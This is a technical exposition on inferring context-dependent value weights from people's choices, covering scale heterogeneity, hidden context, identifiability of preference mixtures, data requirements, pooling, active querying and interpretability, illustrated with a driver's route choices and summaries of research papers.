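People may also choose less carefully in some contexts than in others. If the span condition holds in a context, the learner can find the product β(c)W(c), one number per value. Because the weights sum to one, these numbers add up to β(c), and dividing them by β(c) gives the weights. For example, if the numbers are 8 and 2 on business trips, β is 10 and the weights are (0.8, 0.2). If they are 2 and 2 on holiday, β is 4 and the weights are (0.5, 0.5).

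A learner that assumes one β for all contexts will infer a change in weights when only consistency has changed. Suppose a driver has an efficiency weight of 2/3 on every trip, but β falls from 10 on business trips to 3 on holiday trips. The driver chooses between the city and the highway, and between the tunnel and the bypass from the earlier example.

| | City, not the highway | Tunnel, not the bypass |
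|---|---|---|
| Share on business trips | 34% | 88% |
| Share on holiday trips | 45% | 65% |
| Holiday efficiency weight inferred with β = 10 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

From the first choice alone, the learner would infer that efficiency matters slightly more on holiday, and from the second alone, that it matters much less. Lower consistency brings both shares closer to 50%, so each estimate moves towards the weight at which the driver would be indifferent, which is 8/11 for the city and 4/9 for the tunnel. A learner can detect the conflict and let β vary only if it has data on both choices.

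Economists who study discrete choice call β the scale parameter, and they call differences in β between people or situations scale heterogeneity. The same difficulty arises when the noise has another form. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study the probit model, in which the utilities of the options follow a joint normal distribution. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number changes no choice, so the paper fixes the overall variance by convention.

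The convention for value weights instead fixes their sum at one and lets β vary. Suppose the numbers in βW double from (5, 5) on holiday to (10, 10) on business. Under this convention, the driver has become more consistent, whereas if the noise were fixed, the driver would care twice as much about everything. Both descriptions give the same choice probabilities. Economists often avoid the problem by comparing ratios, such as how much money a traveller would pay to save an hour, because the scale cancels.

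The separation also depends on the units of the scores. Suppose the two numbers are (8, 2) on business and (2, 6) on holiday, so β is 10 on business and 8 on holiday, and the driver seems more consistent on business. Halving the unit of time doubles the efficiency scores and halves the first number in each pair. The pairs become (4, 2) and (1, 6), β becomes 6 and 7, and the driver seems more consistent on holiday, although the choices are the same. If the ratio of the weights differs between contexts, which context has the higher β may depend on the units.

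### Trade-offs between contexts

The purpose of a trip is the same for every route the driver might take, and each comparison in the dataset that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose likewise has a single context. Such data therefore contain no choices between saving a minute on a business trip and saving one on holiday. The learner can infer how much fuel the driver would burn to save a minute in each context, but not whether a minute is worth more in one context than in the other.

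With three or more values, even the direction in which a weight changes between contexts can depend on the units in which the values are measured. Suppose βW for efficiency, sustainability and safety is (4, 4, 2) on business trips and (4, 2, 4) on holiday. The efficiency weight is then 4/10 = 0.4 in both contexts. If the unit for sustainability were twice as large, the sustainability entries would double, and the efficiency weight would rise from 0.29 on business trips to 0.33 on holiday. If the unit for safety were twice as large instead, the efficiency weight would fall from 0.33 on business trips to 0.29 on holiday.

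Ratios of weights are safer to compare across contexts than the weights themselves. The ratio of efficiency to sustainability doubles from 1 on business to 2 on holiday, whatever units are used. Under a fixed grounding, it therefore has a definite meaning to say that, relative to time, fuel matters half as much on holiday as on business, but not to say that time matters equally in both contexts.

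A learner can compare value weights across contexts when the context changes along the way. A driver deciding whether to cross a densely populated district compares time and fuel inside it with time and fuel outside. If the available routes differ enough in all four quantities, how often the driver takes each route determines four values of βW, one for time and one for fuel in each place. The learner can then calculate how much extra fuel the driver would burn outside the district to avoid burning a litre inside it.

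Because one β applies to the whole route, the sum-to-one rule is no longer just a convention. It requires the two numbers for the district to have the same sum as the two for the outside, so three free quantities (β and one efficiency weight for each place) must account for four numbers. With K contexts along a route, the rule imposes K − 1 restrictions that the driver's choices may violate.

Under the rule, a driver cannot care more about everything in one place than in another. The driver in the earlier example had weights of (0.8, 0.2) outside the district and (0.5, 0.5) inside it. With β = 10, the model predicted that this driver would choose the route through the district 86% of the time over an outside route with the same time and fuel. That prediction depends on the weights multiplied by β, which are (8, 2) outside and (5, 5) inside. Because of the rule, fuel could matter more inside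 the district only if time mattered less there.

A driver who minds delays equally everywhere, but minds burning fuel more near people's homes, might instead have weights of (8, 2) outside the district and (8, 8) inside. The ratios in each place are the same as before, but this driver would take the inside route only 8% of the time, as one would expect from somebody who wants to protect the residents. The odd prediction therefore came from normalising the weights separately in each place. A learner could avoid this by keeping weights that sum to one and multiplying them by an intensity for each place, set to 1 outside the district. For this driver, the intensity inside would be 16/10, or 1.6.

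Whether a driver satisfies the rule also depends on the units. The numbers (8, 2) and (4, 6) have equal sums, but doubling the unit for sustainability turns them into (8, 4) and (4, 12), whose sums differ. This is a good reason not to impose the rule along a route unless the units were chosen to make equal sums meaningful.

Even so, if the destination lies inside the district and every route requires the same time there, the driver's choices contain no information about the weight on time inside. Comparing weights across contexts also requires the agent to plan with the weights that will apply later. Some of the models of animal behaviour described earlier assume that agents plan as if their present weights would last. Such an agent never trades off its present priorities against its later ones, so the learner can again compare weights only within each context.

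### When nobody recorded the context

The learner often does not know that the context matters, or has no record of it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the learner's input. Hidden context may be the purpose of a trip, the day of the week or the identity of the person judging.

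The driver's efficiency weight is 0.8 on business and 0.5 on holiday. If 60% of trips are for business and the driver never errs, the driver takes the city route on every business trip and the highway on every holiday trip. A learner that doesn't know the purpose of each trip observes only that the driver chooses the city route 60% of the time. If it fits fixed weights to these choices, it will infer an efficiency weight above 8/11, or about 0.73. But the driver's average efficiency weight is 0.68, and with that weight the highway scores higher. The learner overestimates the average because it observes how often the driver chooses each route, but not that the city route scores only 0.08 higher on business and 0.25 lower on holiday.

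Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the learner fits one score per option with the Bradley-Terry model, using unlimited comparisons between random pairs. Its scores will then rank the options by their Borda count,

BC(a) = average over all options b of P(a preferred to b)

This is a well-known voting rule, with votes weighted by how often each hidden context occurs. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The grant matters greatly to a minority of users, but the learned scores favour leaving it out.

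The learned ranking can contradict the average scores even when a majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking agrees with the average scores if hidden context shifts the score of every option by independent random amounts with the same, reasonably regular distribution. Changing weights don't meet this condition, because when efficiency becomes more important, all the fast routes gain on all the slow ones together, and the size of each shift depends on the route's own scores.

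The Borda theorem also assumes that the learner may give each option any score, but a learner restricted to W·G usually cannot reproduce the Borda ranking exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that a Bradley-Terry learner finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For value weights, the closest fit depends on which pairs of routes the drivers faced. Even with unlimited data, two learners could infer different weights for the same driver if one learns mostly from city trips and the other mostly from rural ones.

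To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each option a distribution of scores instead of a single number. They calculate r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between options. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses where some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the two were combined without labels.

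An ordinary scorer trained on the combined data without the label scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one, compared with 4% for a scorer trained on harmlessness alone. One version of the researchers' method reduced the rate to 13% when they judged each response by the low end of its score distribution.

A low r² shows that judgements conflict, but not why they conflict. The method treats ordinary carelessness as another kind of hidden context, so a careless driver and a driver with changing priorities could get the same r².

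### Recovering a mixture from comparisons

If hidden contexts may be affecting the choices, the learner can try to recover those contexts by fitting a mixture model, as described earlier. Whether it can succeed depends on what it observes.

Anonymous choices between a single pair of options can't show why people disagree, no matter how many choices we observe. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that all produce an even split. Each person may choose at random, half may firmly prefer one option and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the form forces them to pick. The first calls for averaging out the noise, the second for treating people differently, and the third for letting people say that they have no preference.

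The learner can do better when it sees many different trade-offs and the grounding is known. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study a population whose members each rank options by their own weighted sum of known features. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights, where each person's weight vector is first scaled to length one. The learner asks each person about a random trade-off and averages the differences between the preferred and rejected options. The result points in the same direction as the average weights.

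Ge and colleagues' result is compatible with Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem that no method can always recover the ranking by average scores from comparisons alone. The theorem allows scores of any form, while Ge and colleagues assume weighted sums and let the learner ask about every possible trade-off.

The average does not show how much the weights vary. In an example from Ge and colleagues, half the population has weights close to some list θ and the other half close to −θ. Each option in every comparison is then chosen 50% of the time, whatever θ is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the same pairing to prove that single binary choices cannot identify a mixture of weights in a model with noise.

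This counterexample does not apply to value weights, because they are non-negative and so a driver cannot have both a set of weights and its exact opposite. If the driver never errs and there are two values, single comparisons identify the whole mixture. Each trade-off has a break-even efficiency weight t, and the driver takes the faster route exactly when their efficiency weight is above t. The share of trips on which they take the faster route is therefore the share on which their weight is above t. With trade-offs for every t, the learner can recover the full distribution of weights. For the driver above, the share would be 100% for t below 0.5, 60% between 0.5 and 0.8, and zero above 0.8.

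The conclusion also holds for more values. Part of Ge and colleagues' proof shows that single comparisons determine how much more common each set of weights is than its opposite. When the opposite never occurs, this difference is the distribution itself. The argument extends to maximum entropy noise, but only if the learner knows that the noise has exactly that form. Otherwise, either a spread of weights or a different kind of noise could explain the gradual fall in the share of fast routes. Real road networks also offer only some of the trade-offs, so two drivers with different mixtures may be indistinguishable on the roads they use.

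Without a grounding, each hidden type of person may assign any score to any option, so the learner has more unknowns to estimate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, consider two types who both follow the Bradley-Terry model. With n options, there are 2n − 1 unknowns, because each type has n − 1 free scores and the learner must also estimate the share of each type. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of options gives one equation, so four options give six equations for seven unknowns, and five options give ten equations for nine. Zhang and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons among five or more options identify the mixture, except for combinations of scores that together have measure zero. One exception is an equal split between two types with opposite preferences.

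Identifying more types requires rankings of more options. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, consider k types who rank m options according to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer rankings. The mixture of types is not identifiable if m is at most 2k − 1. For two types, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that rankings of four or more options are enough. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a learner given only pairs could sort the data to some extent when there were two types, but did no better than guessing when there were three or four types.

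Li and colleagues give an example of two populations that can't be told apart by rankings of any two or three of four options. In the first population, half the people rank the options A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Only a ranking of all four reveals whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. A shared grounding can sometimes establish this connection between preferences. If A differs from B on every value in the same way as C differs from D, anyone who prefers A to B by a weighted sum must also prefer C to D, which rules out the second population.

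Asking people to choose among three options can help even when there is only one trade-off to observe. Suppose a driver makes half of their trips for business and half for holidays, and can take the highway or either of two nearly identical city routes. The driver always prefers a city route on business and the highway on holiday, and picks at random between the city routes. If only two routes are available, the driver takes each on half of all trips, as would a driver with no preferences. If all three are available, the driver takes the highway on half of trips and each city route on a quarter, while a driver with no preferences takes each route on a third.

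Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this advantage holds generally in the probit model. Choices of the best of three options can determine how the options' utilities vary together, which pairwise choices cannot do. Hidden changes in weights produce this kind of correlation, since both city routes become more attractive when efficiency matters more. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from economics to show that, with noisy choices and a linear reward, one choice among three options per person identifies the distribution of weights, provided the options vary enough.

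If the data do not identify the mixture, the learner may still predict well. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) gives the example of a carmaker that estimates how customers choose between cars. Two sets of coefficients, (−1, 8/3) and (1, 0), imply the same choices. Either set would work for forecasting sales, but the first coefficient is negative in one and positive in the other, so a manager interpreting it could draw opposite conclusions from the two sets.

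Another remedy is to observe the same person more than once. Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per person identify the full distribution of weights, even when weights may be negative. Saravanan and colleagues need only repeated answers to the same question. They subtract the rate at which people contradict themselves from the rate at which two different people disagree, and the result is half the variance due to lasting differences between people.

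When weights depend on context, repeated choices measure noise only if they come from the same context. A driver asked about the same two routes on a business trip and again on holiday may answer differently because their weights have changed, and this method would count the change as noise. Asking a driver twice on one trip and again on another, and then asking other drivers, would separate three sources of disagreement. Contradictions within a trip measure noise, the extra disagreement between one driver's trips comes from context, and any further disagreement between drivers comes from lasting differences in their weights.

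## How much data do contextual weights need?

An agent with m values has m − 1 free weights, because the weights must sum to one. A table with separate weights for each of k contexts has k(m − 1) free weights. A driver who weighs three values and travels for four purposes has eight free weights instead of two. If choice consistency also varies with the purpose, the learner has to estimate twelve numbers. Also distinguishing two kinds of weather and 24 hours of the day would raise the number of contexts to 192 and the free weights to 384.

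A softmax of a linear map needs only m − 1 free coefficients per context feature to produce m weights, since only the ratios between weights matter. Encoding purpose, weather and hour takes 28 features (one constant, three for purpose, one for weather and 23 for the hour), so three weights need 56 coefficients. The saving depends on the assumption that rain changes the ratio between two weights by the same factor at every hour and for every purpose.

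These counts are only a rough guide to the data needed, because eight weights may be easy or nearly impossible to estimate, depending on the options the driver faced.

### How much a trip reveals

In the maximum entropy model, the gradient for the weights is β times the difference between the agent's average scores and the model's. Differentiating once more gives the curvature of the log-likelihood, which for each trip is

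−β² × Cov(G)

Cov(G) is the covariance matrix of the value scores over the available routes, weighted by each route's probability. A sharper curve means fewer values of the weights fit the data well, so a trip reveals more about them when the plausible routes differ more in their scores.

With two values, raising one weight lowers the other, so the relevant quantity is the variance of the difference between the two scores. If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, this variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ). After n trips, the standard error of the efficiency weight is approximately

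1 / (β √(2σ²(1 − ρ)n))

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.95 shrinks 1 − ρ from 1 to 0.05, so the learner needs 20 times as many trips for the same precision. Estimating separate weights for k equally common contexts multiplies that number by k. The table shows the number of trips needed for a standard error of 0.05 when β is 10 and σ is 0.25.

| Correlation between the scores | One set of weights | Four contexts |
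|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 128 |
| 0.95 | 640 | 2,560 |

A driver who makes two trips a day would take three and a half years to make 2,560 trips, and a Swiss dataset of real travel choices has only nine choices per person. Rare contexts require observing even more trips. If one trip in 20 is for a holiday, the learner has to observe 640 trips to collect 32 holiday trips.

Only the correlation between time and fuel across routes for the same trip matters. Longer trips take more of both, but the driver isn't choosing between a long trip and a short one.

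Larger changes in weights are easier to detect. With uncorrelated scores, 16 trips in each of two contexts give a standard error of 0.1 for the difference between the weights, which is enough to detect a drop from 0.8 to 0.5. A drop from 0.6 to 0.5 is a third as large, so detecting it equally reliably would take nine times as many trips.

The number of trips needed also depends on how consistently the driver chooses, which β measures. For a driver with an efficiency weight of 2/3 who chooses between the city and the highway, about 15 trips give a standard error of 0.05 if β is 10. If β is 1, the driver chooses almost at random, and the learner needs about 1,300 trips for the same precision. Perfect consistency doesn't help either, because the choices of a driver who never errs give only inequalities that the weight must satisfy.

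*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that the squared error in the parameters of maximum entropy IRL falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Halving the error therefore takes four times the data. When the model is correct and each action has one certain outcome, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

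The theorem uses the Hessian norm to measure error in the weights, so errors count more when they affect the model's predictions more. When two values nearly always rise and fall together, the measured error can be small even if the learner has divided the weight between them badly.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that, for an expert that never errs, finding every reward function that fits its behaviour can require at least as many observations as there are states, even when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The expert's action in a single state may rule out rewards that its actions everywhere else allow, so in the worst case the learner has to observe the expert in every state.

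### Comparisons for the grounding

The learner needs the value scores before it can estimate any weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough to learn a score that is a weighted sum of p features. For example, if a route's sustainability is a × (litres of fuel) + b × (minutes of idling), then p is 2, and an expert's comparisons of three well-chosen routes can be enough.

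| Route | Fuel | Idling | True score with a = −0.5 and b = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −2.2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | −2.0 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −2.6 |

A perfect judge reports a preference of 0.45 for A over B and 0.60 for A over C. The log-odds of these preferences, about −0.2 and 0.4, are the differences between the routes' scores. This gives the learner two equations, a − 3b = −0.2 and −a + b = 0.4, whose only solution is a = −0.5 and b = −0.1. The proposition's rank condition requires that the three routes do not lie on one line when plotted by fuel and idling. If they did, the second equation would be a multiple of the first.

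With so little data, small errors can change the weights substantially. If the expert reports 0.50 instead of 0.45 for A over B, the solution becomes a = −0.6 and b = −0.2, which doubles the importance of idling. More comparisons would let such errors average out.

The scores in the firefighter simulation follow rules that no weighted sum of the basic features can reproduce. The learner could use a separate feature for each combination of state and action, but with 400 states and five actions, the proposition would then require 2,001 trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighter simulation, and 7,000 even for the road network, where four trajectories could have been enough.

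People could not easily supply 10,000 comparisons for each value. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues told participants in their study to expect 100 simple comparisons to take 8 to 10 minutes. At that pace, 10,000 would take 13 to 17 hours, and graded comparisons would probably take longer. But if the grounding is the same for everyone in every context, the learner has to collect these judgements only once. The simulations don't estimate how many trips the learner would need to infer the weights, because it received exact visit frequencies.

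### Asking how context matters

When context affects the scores, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues aim to save data by learning how context affects each feature separately from how a person trades features off against each other. They assume these trade-offs stay the same across contexts.

For each feature φ_i, such as distance from the stove, a neural network computes a calibrated version φ′_i from the feature and the full state s. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features:

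R(s) = Σ_i θ_i φ′_i(φ_i(s), s)

The learner trains each network separately, using answers to the contextual feature queries described earlier. The answer that two states respect a feature equally is especially useful, because it shows when the feature should not matter. The learner then freezes the networks and can reuse them for anyone with the same grounding, so it estimates only the few numbers θ_i from each person's ordinary preferences.

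Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Each environment had three features, such as the cup's angle and its distance from a laptop. Stove heat and one property of the object (weight, fullness or sharpness) determined how much these features mattered. The learner received 23 numbers describing each state, including these two, which were not labeled as the context.

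The main baseline, JointPref, trained one shared representation on 10, 25 or 50 reward functions so that it might also learn the effects of context. Another baseline, SinglePref, used a single reward function. In this first stage, every method received 100 queries if context affected one feature and 300 if it affected all three. Each method then had to learn ten new reward functions from a few preference queries. The table compares calibrated features with the best JointPref variant on pairs of unseen states.

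| Environment and features affected | Calibrated, 5 queries | JointPref, 5 queries | Calibrated, 10 queries | JointPref, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block, all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil, all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

Across the twelve settings, gains with 5 or 10 queries ranged from 3.9 to 14.9 percentage points. In every setting, calibrated features did better with 5 queries than JointPref did with 10. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needed a tenth as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy.

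That saving applies only to the second stage. Suppose calibrated features need 5 preference queries per reward function where the baseline needs 50, and both also use 300 queries in the first stage. Learning one new reward function then takes 305 queries instead of 350, a saving of 13%. Learning 100 takes 800 instead of 5,300. The method is therefore most useful when many people or tasks can share the calibrated features.

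The simulated users also suited the method well, since their rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features. When context affected only one feature, the method had that feature specified in advance and used all its queries on it, while the baselines had to learn which feature it was. This probably explains part of the method's large advantage in those settings.

Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove, depending on its heat. They wrote down their preferences, answered 100 queries for each feature, and rated four unlabelled models on a scale from 4 to 28. The uncalibrated feature averaged 12.3. Models trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, so most of the improvement came from the first 50 answers.

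The study showed that people can give useful answers to these queries, but it did not test the saving in preference queries, because participants did not go on to teach the robot any trade-offs. It also suggests caution about sharing features between people, since for each feature only six or seven of the twelve participants described the same general preference. One participant, for example, wanted the robot to keep further from a hotter stove except when it was holding a spatula.

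Random queries sometimes missed important situations. In the simulations, which used continuous contexts, the learned features did not fully capture that the stove's distance does not matter when the stove is off.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) had already proposed asking people about individual features as well as whole options. It points out that this may not work when someone has no preferences about the features. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

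### Grouping agents and asking during learning

Estimating one set of weights for each group of similar agents also reduces the data needed. SVSL-P, the algorithm for societies that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues presented at AAMAS 2026, does this and continues to query for comparisons while it learns.

1. Fit the grounding, the groups and their weights to an initial dataset until they reproduce at least 85% of the comparisons.
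2. Let the current policies act in the environment and store the resulting trajectories.
3. At regular intervals, ask some of the agents to compare pairs of these trajectories on each value and overall.
4. Move each agent to the group whose weights best predict its comparisons, then update the weights and the grounding.
5. Improve the policies using the new scores, and return to step 2.

The researchers tested it on 15 simulated firefighters with five different sets of weights, and on 28 simulated cars with 14 sets. The cars' values were achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. SVSL, an earlier algorithm from the same group, learned only from the initial dataset. PbMORL, by other researchers, also collects comparisons during learning but does not group agents, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assigned agents to groups afterwards.

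Hypervolume, the last measure in the table, reflects both how well the groups' policies serve the values and how wide a range of trade-offs they cover. The table shows it as a percentage of the hypervolume of EQL, a baseline that trained its policies on the true scores.

| | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall comparisons predicted | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: single-value comparisons predicted | 85.9% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
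| Firefighters: hypervolume | 0% | 77% | 96% |
| Cars: overall comparisons predicted | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Cars: single-value comparisons predicted | 69.5% | 76.1% | 83.9% |
| Cars: hypervolume | 39% | 97% | 95% |

SVSL predicted more than 90% of the firefighters' overall comparisons, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the policies trained on its scores "incompetent" and explain that the scores failed to generalise. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, which may be unlike anything in the dataset, and there the scores may be badly wrong. Asking about trajectories from the current policies gives the learner a chance to correct such errors.

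SVSL-P also had far more data. The initial dataset contained 100 overall comparisons per firefighter, or 1,500 in total. According to the settings in the supplement, SVSL-P then collected judgements from each of 11 agents on 300 pairs every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. That is about 1.3 million judgements, or 88,000 per firefighter. Each judgement involved three answers, one for each of the two values and one overall. For the cars, the total was 750,000 judgements. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of better questions from that of hundreds of times as many questions.

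Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications would need fewer queries. They also suggest making the value systems depend on context, which would mean learning more weights.

### Borrowing data from other people

A learner with little data on one driver can draw on data from others. It could estimate every driver separately, or fit one set of weights to everyone, which is called complete pooling. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024), which concerns groups of engineering structures, explains that separate models are unreliable for members with little data, while a single model fits individual members poorly. Hierarchical Bayesian models offer a compromise called partial pooling. They assume that individual parameters come from a common distribution and estimate that distribution too. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf applied this approach to IRL in *Bayesian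 multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), for one agent performing several tasks or several agents performing the same one.

Suppose the weights drivers place on efficiency when on holiday have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and one driver's holiday trips give an estimate of 0.8. If the weights across drivers and the error in that estimate are both normally distributed, the best estimate of the driver's weight is an average of 0.5 and 0.8, each counted in inverse proportion to its variance. The results below use the same β and σ as before.

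| Holiday trips | Correlation between the scores | Standard error of the driver's own estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The weight of 0.51 in the bottom row may well be the best available guess, but it comes almost entirely from other drivers' choices. Anyone who reports pooled weights as an individual's values should also report how much of each estimate comes from that individual's own choices.

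Pooling can work across contexts as well as across people. With 100 drivers, three values and four purposes, a separate set of weights for each driver and purpose has 800 free weights. If each purpose changes the ratios between weights by the same factors for every driver, 206 numbers are enough. A hierarchical model can start from this assumption and let individual drivers depart from it when their data support doing so.

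*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) used a simpler form of pooling with real people. A robot recommended actions that traded a person's health against time, and the person accepted or rejected each one. The health and time weights summed to one, and the learner used Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the health weight after every response. It started from an average distribution built from earlier participants' data in one experiment, and with all weights equally likely in another, to represent having no such data.

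If people fall into distinct types, their average weights may not fit any of them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Bayesian methods that sort trajectories into clusters, each with its own reward function. Methods based on a Dirichlet process don't require the number of clusters in advance.

### Individual weights on shared features

Research on language models combines a large shared dataset with a few comparisons from each new user. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give user h's reward for response y to prompt x as

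r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w_h

A neural network can learn the features φ from many people's overall comparisons, as long as each comparison has an anonymous label for the person who made it. For a new user, the learner freezes φ and estimates only w_h. This problem is convex, as is estimating W with a fixed grounding. But the features have no names and the weights may be negative, so w_h is not a set of value weights.

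Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error on the whole population. With m people and n comparisons from each, the bound is roughly proportional to

√((A/n + B) / m)

Here A measures how much the error varies between comparisons by the same person, and B measures how much the average error varies between people. Collecting more comparisons from the same people reduces only the part of the bound that involves A. If A equals B and there are 1,000 comparisons in total, the bound is about seven times as large with 10 people answering 100 questions each as with 1,000 people answering one each.

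If contexts are a random sample from some larger set, similar reasoning favours observing many contexts briefly over a few at length. This applies to learning what people or contexts have in common. One comparison is not enough to estimate an individual's weights, so each new user still has to supply several.

In the main experiments, simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The learner was not given these properties and had to find its own features. With 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their other preferences. When the learner instead took its features from an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between people, adapting the weights did not improve on that model. Averaging over people had apparently removed the differences that individual weights would need to represent.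 Two language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same 10 examples in a prompt.

Another experiment replaced individual users with reward models trained on human preferences. With 50 comparisons for each new "user", Barreto and colleagues' method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. These reward models average over many people, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many comparisons a real individual would have to make.

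Later methods use the same basic structure. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe, a method by Bose and colleagues in which all users share a small set of reward directions and differ only in their weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a network to infer a probability distribution for a new user from a few comparisons and derives the user's weights from that distribution.

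### Choosing informative questions

When the learner can choose its questions, it can get by with fewer of them. In active querying, it picks the comparison that it expects to reveal most, given what it already knows. For two options and two values, the information that one answer provides about the efficiency weight w is

β² d² p(1 − p)

where d is how quickly the difference between the options' totals changes with w, and p is the probability of choosing one of them. A good question therefore involves a large trade-off and an answer that the learner can't already predict.

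The best question can depend on the context. Suppose β is 10, and the learner estimates that a driver's efficiency weight is about 0.67 on business trips and 0.45 on holiday. The question can compare either the city and the highway, for which d is 1.1, or the tunnel and the bypass from the earlier example, for which d is 0.9.

| Question | Information on business | Information on holiday |
|---|---|---|
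| City or highway? | 27 | 5 |
| Tunnel or bypass? | 8 | 20 |

On business trips, one answer about the city is about as useful as three about the tunnel, while on holiday one answer about the tunnel is about as useful as four about the city. Putting the same question to the driver in both contexts would waste much of the driver's time in one of them.

These calculations rely on the current estimates, which may be poor at the start. If the learner wrongly estimates the holiday weight at 0.67, it will keep selecting questions about the city, and the driver's answers will correct the estimate only slowly. Starting with a range of plausible weights and averaging the information over them makes this less likely.

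A learner that only observes trips cannot control which routes a driver chooses between. Researchers could instead ask drivers about imagined trips, including ones in contexts that rarely occur, but people may not drive the way they say they would.

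## Can people read and check the learned weights?

Suppose a learner infers that a driver's weights are 0.6 for efficiency, 0.3 for sustainability and 0.1 for safety. She can read these numbers and disagree with any of them. If the learner had instead trained a neural network to score routes, she could look up any route's score, but she could not find her concern for safety among the network's parameters.

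*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes two ways to explain a reward function: listing its features and their weights, or showing examples of the behaviour it rewards. Listing them works best when the reward consists of a few features that people understand, and value weights are meant to provide such a reward.

### What the numbers mean

If two drivers' weights share a grounding, a reader can compare them directly. A reader can also work out how a driver would choose if her priorities changed. Suppose the driver says safety matters more to her than its learned weight suggests, and raises that weight to 0.28. If the other two weights keep their ratio, the new weights are (0.48, 0.24, 0.28), and anyone can recalculate every route's total. To make the same correction to a neural reward model, the learner would usually need new comparisons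 and more training, which might change other preferences too.

Her efficiency weight has dropped from 0.6 to 0.48, but she would still accept the same delay to save a litre of fuel, so a single weight means little without the others.

A value can have a larger weight than another and still not decide the choice. The driver who gave efficiency twice the weight of sustainability still took the slower highway. Weights also don't measure how often a value affects the outcome. If every route to work is equally safe, even a safety weight of 0.9 makes no difference to the choice.

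Weights from different groundings are not comparable, even if the values have the same names. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how important seven qualities of chatbot responses were to them and then rated 29,347 responses. In one grounding, the researchers measured these qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". In another, they used other participants' opinions of the chatbot that wrote the response.

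People who called a quality more important gave it more weight on average when it was measured from opinions, but not when it was measured from the text. With the opinion measures, each standard deviation of stated importance added 0.85 points, on a 100-point scale, to the effect of a one-standard-deviation improvement in that quality. Depending on the measure, a reader could conclude from the same ratings that people follow their stated priorities or that they ignore them. The opinion measures average over many people, so they may also have done better because they were less noisy. The count of numbers and capitalised words hardly tracked how factual people found a response, so it would be misleading to call its weight a weight on factuality.

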